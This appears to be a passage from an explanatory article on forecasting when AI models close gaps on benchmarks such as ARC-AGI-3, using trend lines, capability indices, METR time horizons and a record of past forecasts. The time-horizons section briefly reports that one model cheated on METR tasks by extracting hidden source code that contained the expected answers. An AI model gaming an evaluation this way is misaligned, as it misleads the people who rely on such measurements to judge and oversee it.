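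Benchmarks also tend to saturate in groups. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, described three waves, which came with models about as capable as GPT-4, with reasoning models, and with the first reliable coding agents. Each wave closed several gaps at once. Reasoning models saturated some mathematics tests that were designed to be hard, but GPQA, a set of science questions that experts wrote and cross-checked, was still unsaturated when they arrived. It came out at the end of 2023 and lasted about two years. A benchmark's lifetime therefore depends heavily on how soon after its release the next wave arrives, which a list of past lifetimes doesn't show.

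A benchmark's release date can also be the wrong starting point for measuring how long a gap takes to close, because models may make progress on the benchmark before then. Epoch AI's Tom Adamczewski designed MirrorCode to be very hard. It requires an AI to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Before he released it, models could already rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

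### A straight line through the scores

Scores on one benchmark often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The logit turns this S-shape into a straight line. For a score *p* at time *t*, written as a fraction, the forecaster fits

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = a + bt$$

The left side is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Two dated scores are enough to draw the line. If their logits are *L₁* and *L₂*, the line reaches a target score *q* at

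$$t_q = t_2 + (t_2-t_1)\,\frac{\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-L_2}{L_2-L_1}$$

With more data, forecasters usually fit the line only to frontier models, those that beat every earlier model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) calls this a one-step forecast because it goes directly from release date to score.

The method is weakest when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a benchmark with 100 tasks that a model either solves or fails, going from 50 solved tasks to 51 raises the logit by 0.04. Going from one to two raises it by 0.70, almost 18 times as much, and so does going from 98 to 99. A single lucky success near either end therefore looks like a large advance. Real progress there can also leave the score unchanged, since a model may come much closer to solving many tasks without finishing any of them. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% have no logit,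 so the line can't include GPT-3's zero on the original ARC or GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

The true ends of the scale may not be 0% and 100%. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and wrong answer keys can keep a perfect solver below 100%. The usual correction rescales the score between the real floor and the real ceiling before taking the logit, but a small error in the ceiling can then change the result a lot. A score of 94% has a logit of 2.75 if the ceiling is 100%, and 4.54 if it is 95%.

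### ARC-AGI-3 from the floor

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much this matters. The best score was 0.37% (logit −5.596) at launch on 25 March 2026, 0.43% (−5.445) on 1 May and 7.78% (−2.473) on 9 July.

A forecaster working in May had the first two scores. The logit had risen by 0.151 in 37 days, or 0.0041 per day, and had to rise another 5.445 to reach zero, which is a score of 50%. At that rate it would take another 1,335 days, until the end of December 2029.

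By July the same forecaster could instead draw the line through the scores from 25 March and 9 July. The logit had risen by 3.123 in 106 days, or 0.0295 per day, and had to rise another 2.473 to reach 50%. At that rate it would get there in 84 days, on 1 October 2026. GPT-6 Astra actually passed 50% on 2 September, with both harnesses. The first forecast was more than three years too late, and the second was about a month too late.

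The May forecast also compared scores calculated under two scoring rules, because the baseline and the cap changed in April, between the March and May scores. ARC Prize estimates that the change added about half a percentage point, eight times the rise from March to May. There is no simple way to correct for this, because subtracting half a point from the May score makes it negative, and adding half a point to the March score makes it higher than the May score.

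Even the March starting point is uncertain. The launch announcement gave 0.26% for frontier AI, and the version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated 20 April, six days after the change, gives 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. The choice hardly affects the July forecast but decides the one from May:

| March score | 50% reached, using 1 May (0.43%) | 50% reached, using 9 July (7.78%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | June 2027 | 22 September 2026 |
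| 0.37% | December 2029 | 1 October 2026 |
| 0.50% | never | 10 October 2026 |

These differences correspond to very little play. The May forecast relied on a rise of 0.06 points in the average over 55 hidden games, which equals 3.3 points on one game. Finishing the tutorial level of a single six-level game at human speed is worth more than that, at 4.8 points.

The July line was fairly accurate after the crossing. Its prediction of 30% for 2 September was far too low, but it predicted 76% for 9 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the Standard harness. Extrapolating from two points can still mislead after scores have risen above the floor. The scores of 9 July and 24 July, when Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, came from different companies only 15 days apart. A line through them reaches 50% on 1 August, a month too early.

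Two scores under 1% can't show when a gap will close, and an honest forecaster in May would have said so. But waiting for more scores leaves little warning, since the first score that made the trend line usable came only 55 days before the gap was half closed. Anyone who needs earlier warning has to use evidence from outside the benchmark.

### Going through a capability index

A capability index supplies such evidence. It is a single number for a model's general ability, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that model *m* scores on benchmark *b*

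$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope *α* depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, *α* is large and scores rise quickly once models reach that level. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the known scores. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, because models tested on several link the benchmarks to one another. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

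The forecast then takes two steps, from date to index and from index to score. If the best model has capability *C₀* today and the frontier rises by *g* units a year, the score reaches *q* after

$$\frac{1}{g}\left(D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - C_0\right)\ \text{years}$$

Ho and colleagues estimated *g* at 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The advantage of using *g* is that it comes from a long series covering many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on a handful of scores on the new benchmark.

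Pimpale and colleagues measured how much this helps in a backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks, repeatedly fitting the method to older models and using it to predict newer ones' scores. For frontier models, predicting scores directly from release date gave a typical error (root mean square) of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 9.5 points when they predicted each model's Elo first, a rating based on which of two models' answers users prefer, and to 8.2 points when they instead first predicted an index computed from the other benchmarks. But when they started from the computation used in training rather than the release date, predicting Elo first raised the error from 11.9 to 19.7 points. Each round included few frontier models, so small differences between the methods mean little.

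The second step still needs *D* and *α* for the new benchmark, and scores near the floor make them hard to estimate. ARC-AGI-3's 0.43% in May fixes only the product *α(C − D)*, at −5.44. With a slope of 4, the benchmark's difficulty would be 1.36 units above the best model's capability, and at 0.55 units a year the 50% mark would be about two and a half years away. With a slope of 10, it would be one year away. Scores under 1% fit both slopes about equally well. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, as most of the scores are on what they call the "flat part of the sigmoid". Overestimating difficulty makes the forecast too late.

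The growth rate isn't constant either. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A gap of 0.55 units takes 19 months to close at the first rate and under 10 at the second. But their method also detected a break in 38% of simulations that contained none.

A more basic objection is that ability isn't one number. In the formula, a model with higher capability scores higher on every benchmark. But ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, by 92.5% to 90.4%, and behind it on ARC-AGI-3, by 7.78% to 30.16%. An index could at best rate the two models as equal, which would predict equal scores on each benchmark. Some of the difference probably comes from the harness, but an index can't represent that either. The problem is likely to be worst for benchmarks that rely on adversarial selection. Ho and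 colleagues themselves suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may be better when the benchmark depends on a separate skill.

### Time horizons

The fourth method measures ability in human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has professionals complete software tasks against the clock, then runs models on the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original formula for the chance that model *j* succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

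$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta_j\log_2 t$$

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this chance is one half, so $h_j = 2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$. (Here *α* is the model's ability, not the slope from the index formula.) GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can handle, not how long the model works on it. A model doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

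Horizons have grown exponentially, which gives a simple forecast. If the horizon is *h₀* at time *T₀* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches length *H* at

$$T = T_0 + d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h_0}$$

The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but possibly closer to every four months from 2024. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra based a forecast on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too low, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

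To turn a horizon into a benchmark score, the forecaster needs to know how long each task takes humans. The formula uses that time to give the AI's chance of success on each task, and the predicted score is the average of those chances. This method requires more data than the others, and it works only if tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI.

### Human minutes and easy tasks

For tasks that people find easy, human completion time can be a very poor predictor of AI performance. In ARC-AGI-3, an extreme case, people who finished a game took a median of 8.1 minutes. With a time horizon of 12 hours and METR's average slope of 0.6, Claude Opus 4.6 should complete about 98% of tasks that short, but it scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. Although that score isn't a completion rate, no scoring rule can account for a difference this large. The horizon was measured on software tasks, and the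 games require something else that can't be inferred from how long people take to finish them.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared models' time horizons on nine benchmarks. On software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On visual computer use, where the model uses a desktop or website by looking at the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, so models that could do an hour of programming failed at tasks that take a person a minute or two.

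But computer use was improving at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which at four months each is a lag of just under two years. If the rates had stayed equal, a forecaster could have predicted when that gap would close by shifting the software trend by that lag. This is risky because rates also varied. Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months per doubling, at which a factor of 50 would take more than nine years.

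The figure for computer use is rough because it rests mainly on OSWorld, a test of simple desktop tasks. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, not results for each task, so it had to assume that success fell with task length as steeply as it does for software. It took human times from the lengths of demonstrations and adjusted them because people succeeded only 72% of the time. OSWorld's developers also traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. A model that understands a task but clicks in the wrong place will have a short measured time horizon, which more accurate clicking could lengthen very quickly.

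In some domains, length has almost no relation to difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Taken literally, the trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a question about a long film may depend on only a few moments in it. METR excluded from its main analysis data where doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. It listed ARC among the puzzles it might study later, and warned that designers had built some such puzzles to be harder for AI than for people.

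Even for software, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks without assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. GAIA's questions, which take people 6 to 17 minutes, and most of the successful ARC-AGI-3 games fall in this range. If the same holds outside software, a horizon's growth through that range does little to help predict when such gaps will close.

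### Horizons longer than the test

METR's method had the same problem at the top of its scale that ARC-AGI-3 forecasts had at the bottom. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails. Understanding AI explained that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper limit on its horizon. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

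The suite had few of the long tasks that mattered most. Of the 228 tasks in the version that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 were at least eight hours long, and only five of those had measured human times rather than estimates.

A single horizon estimate can then be unreliable, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR put its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and above 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. With a doubling time of four months, the difference between the lowest and highest equals about a year and a half of progress.

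The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error of a factor of 2.3 would shift a forecast by about five months if horizons double every four months, which is tolerable. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias ErnestScribbler could not rule out. The recorded times for harder tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the measured growth would be too slow.

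METR extended its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Longer tasks allow the scale to measure longer horizons, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that the old relation between human time and difficulty may not hold for them. If difficulty levels off again somewhere beyond 30 hours, measured horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply there, horizons could stall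 while models keep improving.

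## The record of benchmark forecasts

Researchers, forecasting sites and play-money markets have published dated predictions of AI benchmark scores since at least 2019, and many of those dates have passed. Most predict the best score on a fixed date. A few predict when AI will pass a threshold, which is closer to predicting when a gap will close.

### Backtests

David Owen of Epoch AI ran an early backtest in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He fitted curves to the scores of models trained with less computation, then used the curves to predict the scores of models trained with about ten times as much. His predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than the average human rater, were off by about 6 percentage points on average. His predictions for individual tasks were off by about 18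 points, because errors on different tasks no longer cancelled out. A benchmark built from one kind of puzzle, such as ARC, is more like a single task than a broad average, so the larger figure is probably the better guide to the error to expect when forecasting its scores.

Owen's method also requires the amount of computation used in training. Most developers no longer publish that figure, so Pimpale and colleagues forecast frontier models from release dates instead. Some of the test periods in their backtest lasted only two months, so its typical errors of 8 to 13 points may understate how far off a forecast would be after a year. The backtest also covered question-and-answer benchmarks, whereas their published forecasts were for AI agents that write code and use tools.

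### MATH and MMLU

Forecasting is harder when the results aren't yet known. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. His *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) reported that AI had improved at mathematics much faster than the forecasters had predicted.

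When the forecasting contest began, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters' median prediction for the best score was 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, about 38 points above the forecast and close to the level expected for 2025. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57% and the result was 68%.

Both results fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given a 90% chance. The contest's website limited how wide a range they could enter, which may have made them look more confident than they were, but that doesn't explain a median that was off by 38 points. Their other two forecasts, for image and video recognition, were closer. Progress was slower than they expected on the image benchmark, which tests whether a model still recognizes images altered to fool it.

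The MATH forecasters had very few published results to extrapolate from. Nearly all came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had answered without first writing out their reasoning. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3%, wrote out its reasoning and took the most common answer from many attempts. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did.

He then made his own forecasts for June 2023, giving a probability to every possible score. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. When he made these forecasts, he had another year of scores and knew how much step-by-step reasoning helped.

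### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, gathered forecasts from a much larger group. It asked its readers to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, most participants had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this group was more inclined than most people to predict fast progress.

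The survey participants' median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, very close to the result of 40.7%. Their median was also close for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. On its scale, the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1. The median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, although that result covers only five of the seven problems. Some participants predicted scores above 1.82, the highest score possible according to the survey's own figures.

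They did worse on the other three. On Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. On OSWorld, the test of simple desktop tasks, they expected 60%. Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. On SWE-Bench Verified, 500 real programming problems from the software site GitHub, they expected 88% and the result was 80.9%.

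Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks. Their average error was 10 points on the four benchmarks scored in percent, and 13 or more on two of them. Predicting no change from the best scores at the end of 2024 would have produced an average error of 30 points, so the forecasters anticipated most of the year's progress.

The forecasters' written reasons help explain the two largest misses, an underestimate on Cybench and an overestimate on SWE-Bench Verified. On Cybench, several argued that the tasks were hard without extrapolating from existing scores. Many also thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, since these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. On SWE-Bench Verified, forecasters argued that companies were working hard to raise their scores and that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores reach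 the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and isn't sure why the score stayed lower. One clue is that all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, which is less than the median forecast for a single system.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used their statistical method to forecast three of the same benchmarks for January 2026, predicting 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, 66% on Cybench and 0.73 on RE-Bench. The first two forecasts were within four points of the survey's medians and missed in the same directions. On RE-Bench, the survey was nearly right, but the statistical forecast was much too low.

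Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. They had fitted their curves almost entirely to models released before the reasoning models of late 2024, which can spend much more computation on each answer. The forecasters in the survey could take this change into account. The RE-Bench forecast also relied on scores for only eight models, and METR had made little effort to get the models' best performance.

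These forecasts also depended heavily on the choice of harness. The 87% forecast for SWE-Bench Verified assumed the best publicly known harness. With the simple harness that Pimpale and colleagues built, the forecast was 54%. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best one.

The third forecast for SWE-Bench Verified came from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It predicted a score of 85% by the middle of that year, up from 72%. The best score by then was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a gain of 2.5 points rather than the predicted 13. The best score was still below 85% at the end of the year.

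The same review estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions ran at about 65% of the forecast pace. That figure covers revenue and computing power as well as benchmarks, and it depends on the averaging method. Weighting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the AI Futures Project prefers to average over categories because seven of the 15 concern computing power.

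According to the review, METR's measured time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the AI Futures Project originally published. An error in that graph made it show faster growth than the model predicted.

Ajeya Cotra finished third in the AI Digest survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from about 2% to about 24% a week after she entered her forecast.

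### First results for 2026

Cotra, by contrast, underestimated progress in her forecasts for the end of 2026. She had given a one-in-five chance that the longest time horizon would be under 15 hours, and by the spring she considered even her 24-hour median far too low. The size of the error is uncertain because METR can't measure such long horizons reliably.

She also listed five tasks that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of the year, and expected to be right about four of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. Faisal reports that by December OpenAI had produced a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. That forecast now looks much too cautious, although the second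 proof doesn't fit her wording exactly because a mathematician worked on it with the AI.

### Forecasts for ARC

Fewer people have forecast scores on tests made from tasks that people find easy. In July 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question about when an AI would score 85% on the original ARC. Four people answered, with a median forecast of July 2026 and a 25% chance of a date before late June 2025. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) records the answer as 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's results, which was more than 18 months before the median forecast.

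A second group of 12 people gave a median of August 2025 for nearly the same event. Their error is hard to measure because their question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), was still open on 22 February 2025, two months after the other question had closed. If o3's 87.5% counts, the median was more than seven months late. If it doesn't, perhaps because the run used so much computation, the forecasters were predicting a different event.

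The next forecast concerned ARC Prize's 2025 offline competition on ARC-AGI-2. On the site Good Judgment Open, 17 people predicted the winner's score. When the question closed on 4 November 2025, they gave a 54% chance that it would be between 20% and 30% (Good Judgment Open, *What will be the level of accuracy achieved*, 2025). ARC Prize announced a winning score of 24%. This forecast was easier than the others because the competition was ending and its public leaderboard already gave a rough idea of the result.

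Few people expected the result of the next competition. On Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money, the price of a bet can be read as a probability. In December 2025, the market *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* implied a 21% chance for 2025–2026, but it apparently had only two traders. Another market, *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*, had about 83 traders and stood at 45% on 17 June 2026.

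One of its bettors, apparently a bot, put the chance at 12% because the best competition entry had scored 24%, the prize required 85%, and eight months remained to close the gap. It also took the release of ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that ARC Prize didn't expect anyone to win soon.

In December 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private test set. Yi-Chia Chen had the highest score, 91.25%, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that he won the Grand Prize. Frieder reached 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard with a freely available language model and four modest graphics cards. Participation also grew, from 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in 2025 to 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 competitions in 2026. Someone predicting the 2026 scores from the 2025 result would have had to foresee this increase in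 effort as well as better models.

The market's 45% probably reflects disagreement about its rules as well as about AI, so it can't be read simply as the chance of a score above 85%. That threshold was the main rule, but under another clause, any payout of the ARC Grand Prize would count if ARC Prize changed the conditions. In March 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page promised the prize to that year's top scorer, whatever the score. ARC Prize's later version gives it to the team with the best write-up and sets aside a separate bonus for 85%. A trader who read the clause literally should have considered a payout nearly certain.

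### The markets on ARC-AGI-3

The markets on ARC-AGI-3 had the same problem. On 17 June 2026, the roughly 26 traders in Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave a 52% chance to a date before January 2027, which put the median in late December. GPT-6 Astra passed 50% on 2 September, so the median was nearly four months too late. The traders also gave a 15% chance to a date before 1 July, two weeks away, although no official score had exceeded 1.5%. That 15% was almost certainly too high, but with so few people betting, nobody had corrected it.

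When ARC Prize changed its scoring in April, the market's creator wanted to keep the original rules but could not calculate the old scores, because ARC Prize doesn't publish results for individual hidden games. The market switched to the more generous rules after people had placed bets. The change did not affect the outcome, since Astra was well above the threshold with both harnesses.

The definition mattered more for Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, which asked whether any model would match the official human baseline. On 1 May the market probability was 16%, with about 75 traders. Several objected that the baseline was close to the best human performance on each level. One had played a game in 469 moves, fewer than the baseline total of 577, but scored only 76.6% because they used too many moves on a couple of levels. Another expected AI to finish nearly all the games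 by the end of the year but score between 4% and 25% because it would use too many moves.

By November, AI had matched the baseline with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness. ARC Prize had not yet introduced that distinction when the traders placed their bets. The trader who expected 4% to 25% was far too low on either measure, and had made the same mistake about efficiency as ARC Prize's staff. ARC Prize found that a frontier model that understands how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as people do, so understanding and efficiency arrived almost together.

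### The forecasts compared

The table leaves out the backtests, along with the forecasts that had only two participants or no clear outcome. Scores and errors are in percentage points except for RE-Bench, which has its own scale.

| Forecaster (number of people) | Forecast made | Target | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest | 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 too low |
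| Same | 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% | 11 too low |
| Metaculus (4) | July–Dec. 2024 | 85% on ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | 20 Dec. 2024 | 18 months too late |
| AI Digest survey (421) | from Dec. 2024 | SWE-Bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 too high |
| Same | same | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 too low |
| Same | same | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 13 too low |
| Same | same | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 1 too low |
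| Same | same | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Feb. 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified, Jan. 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | 6 too high |
| Same | Feb. 2025 | Cybench, Jan. 2026 | 66% | 82% | 16 too low |
| Same | Feb. 2025 | RE-Bench, Jan. 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |
| Same | Feb. 2025 | Score of 1 on RE-Bench | Dec. 2026 | by end of 2025 | about a year too late |
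| AI Futures Project | Apr. 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 too high |
| Good Judgment Open (17) | Nov. 2025 | Winning score, ARC Prize 2025 | 54% chance of 20–30% | 24% | correct range |
| Manifold (about 75) | 1 May 2026 | Human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 | 16% chance | reached with one harness | chance too low, if that harness counts |
| Manifold (about 26) | 17 June 2026 | 50% on ARC-AGI-3 | late Dec. 2026 | 2 Sept. 2026 | nearly 4 months too late |
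| Manifold (about 83) | 17 June 2026 | ARC Grand Prize before 2027 | 45% chance | won in Dec. 2026 | chance too low |

These are far fewer than 17 independent tests. Three rows concern SWE-Bench Verified in the same year, and their forecasters knew one another's work. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, also took part in the AI Digest survey. The three Manifold prices add up to 1.13, so traders expected about one of the three events. All three happened, if the Provider Adapter counts, but one fast year for AI could easily have produced them all.

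### New and established benchmarks

Forecasts are not always worse for new benchmarks, which have few past scores. FrontierMath was only a month or two old when the survey opened, and the median forecast missed by less than a point. On MATH, however, the 2021 forecasters had almost no history and missed by 38 points, while Steinhardt came close with another year of results.

The score at the time of the forecast is a better guide to the direction of the error. When AI scored below about 35%, as on MATH, OSWorld, Cybench and ARC-AGI-3, forecasts were too low or too late, except on FrontierMath, where they were nearly exact. All three forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified were too high, and the best score was already about 72% when the later ones were made. We would expect this pattern if people underestimate how steeply scores rise in the middle of the curve and how much they slow down near the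 top. MMLU doesn't fit the pattern, because the forecast was too low even though the best models already answered nearly half the questions correctly in 2021. With fewer than ten benchmarks, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

### Before and after a new method

The largest errors came just before developers introduced a new way of training or using models. Developers introduced step-by-step reasoning between the MATH forecast and its outcome, and o3, a model trained to reason at length, appeared while Metaculus users still didn't expect a high score on ARC until 2026. Forecasters rarely know that such a change is coming, and often they can tell that a method was important only after scores jump.

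The AI Digest survey can be used to estimate how much seeing the jump helped forecasters, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 participants who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after. Kokotajlo came 41st overall and eighth among the early group, so the top 41 included eight early participants (6% of that group) and 33 later ones (12%). Participants who could have seen o3's scores were therefore about twice as likely to rank that high. The ranking also covered revenue and other questions, so the effect of seeing the scores on benchmark forecasts alone could be larger or smaller.

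Forecasters can also expect too much from a new method. Some survey participants argued that reasoning models would be especially good at SWE-Bench Verified, where o3 had just raised the best score from 55% to 71.7%. The best score rose only nine more points in the following year.

### Scores and dates

The size of an error depends on whether the forecaster predicts a score or a date. The line through ARC-AGI-3's March and July scores predicted that AI would reach 50% only a month later than it did, but the score it predicted for 2 September was 33 points too low. By contrast, *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score at the end of the year was only four points short, but the predicted score was already six months overdue.

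In the steep middle of the curve, a small error in timing produces a large error in the score. Scores rise slowly near the top, so a small error there can mean a delay of many months. Someone who wants to know when a gap will close should therefore ask forecasters for a date and judge them by how well they have predicted dates before. That record is short, and the ranges have been wide. Pimpale and colleagues gave a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033 for a score of 1 on RE-Bench. The outcome was compatible with that range, but the range was so wide that nearly any other outcome of concern to a planner would have been too.

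### Comparison with simple trend lines

Human forecasters did much better on ARC than a trend line through the early scores. On the original benchmark, the trend line was off by decades and the Metaculus median by a year and a half. On ARC-AGI-3, the trend line drawn in May was more than three years late, while the Manifold median in June was less than four months late. Traders may have seen slightly newer results, but they did better mainly because they didn't treat tiny changes near zero as a trend. The trend line drawn in July, once there was a usable score, did better than the traders had in June.

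Where scores were already high, a forecast of no change did well. A prediction in April 2025 that SWE-Bench Verified would stay at 72% would have been off by 2.5 points at mid-year, while *AI 2027* was off by 10.5. Over the whole of 2025, predicting no change from o3's score would have been nine points too low, only slightly worse than the survey's forecast, which was seven points too high. But on Cybench and OSWorld, a forecast of no change would have missed by nearly 50 points.

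### Forecasts that have not resolved

The date forecasts in the table were all too late, partly because of how such questions work. A question about when AI will pass a threshold can be answered only after AI passes it. If people forecast dates for ten thresholds and AI reaches three earlier than forecast, those three enter the record first and make forecasters look too cautious. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, only 69 had a clear answer.

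Forecasts of a score on a fixed date are fairer evidence, because they resolve no matter how fast progress is. Their errors are more mixed. On the survey's four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast was too low by less than 7 percentage points on average, and Cybench accounted for most of that error. The case for moving every forecast earlier is therefore weaker than the ARC results suggest.

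Moravec's date for household robots, the oldest forecast about tasks that people find easy, was also too early. Nobody built a benchmark to test it, so it doesn't appear in tables of resolved questions, although it was wrong by more years than any forecast in them.

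## What earlier closed gaps turned out to show

Designers of tests that people pass and machines fail usually say which ability a machine would need to pass. Once the gap has closed, researchers can check whether the machines have that ability. Some relied on a shortcut, a pattern in the data that let them find the right answer without the ability. Others passed because developers had trained them on material very similar to the test. In the remaining cases, AI had improved broadly, and its scores also rose on tests that nobody had prepared it for.

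### CAPTCHAs

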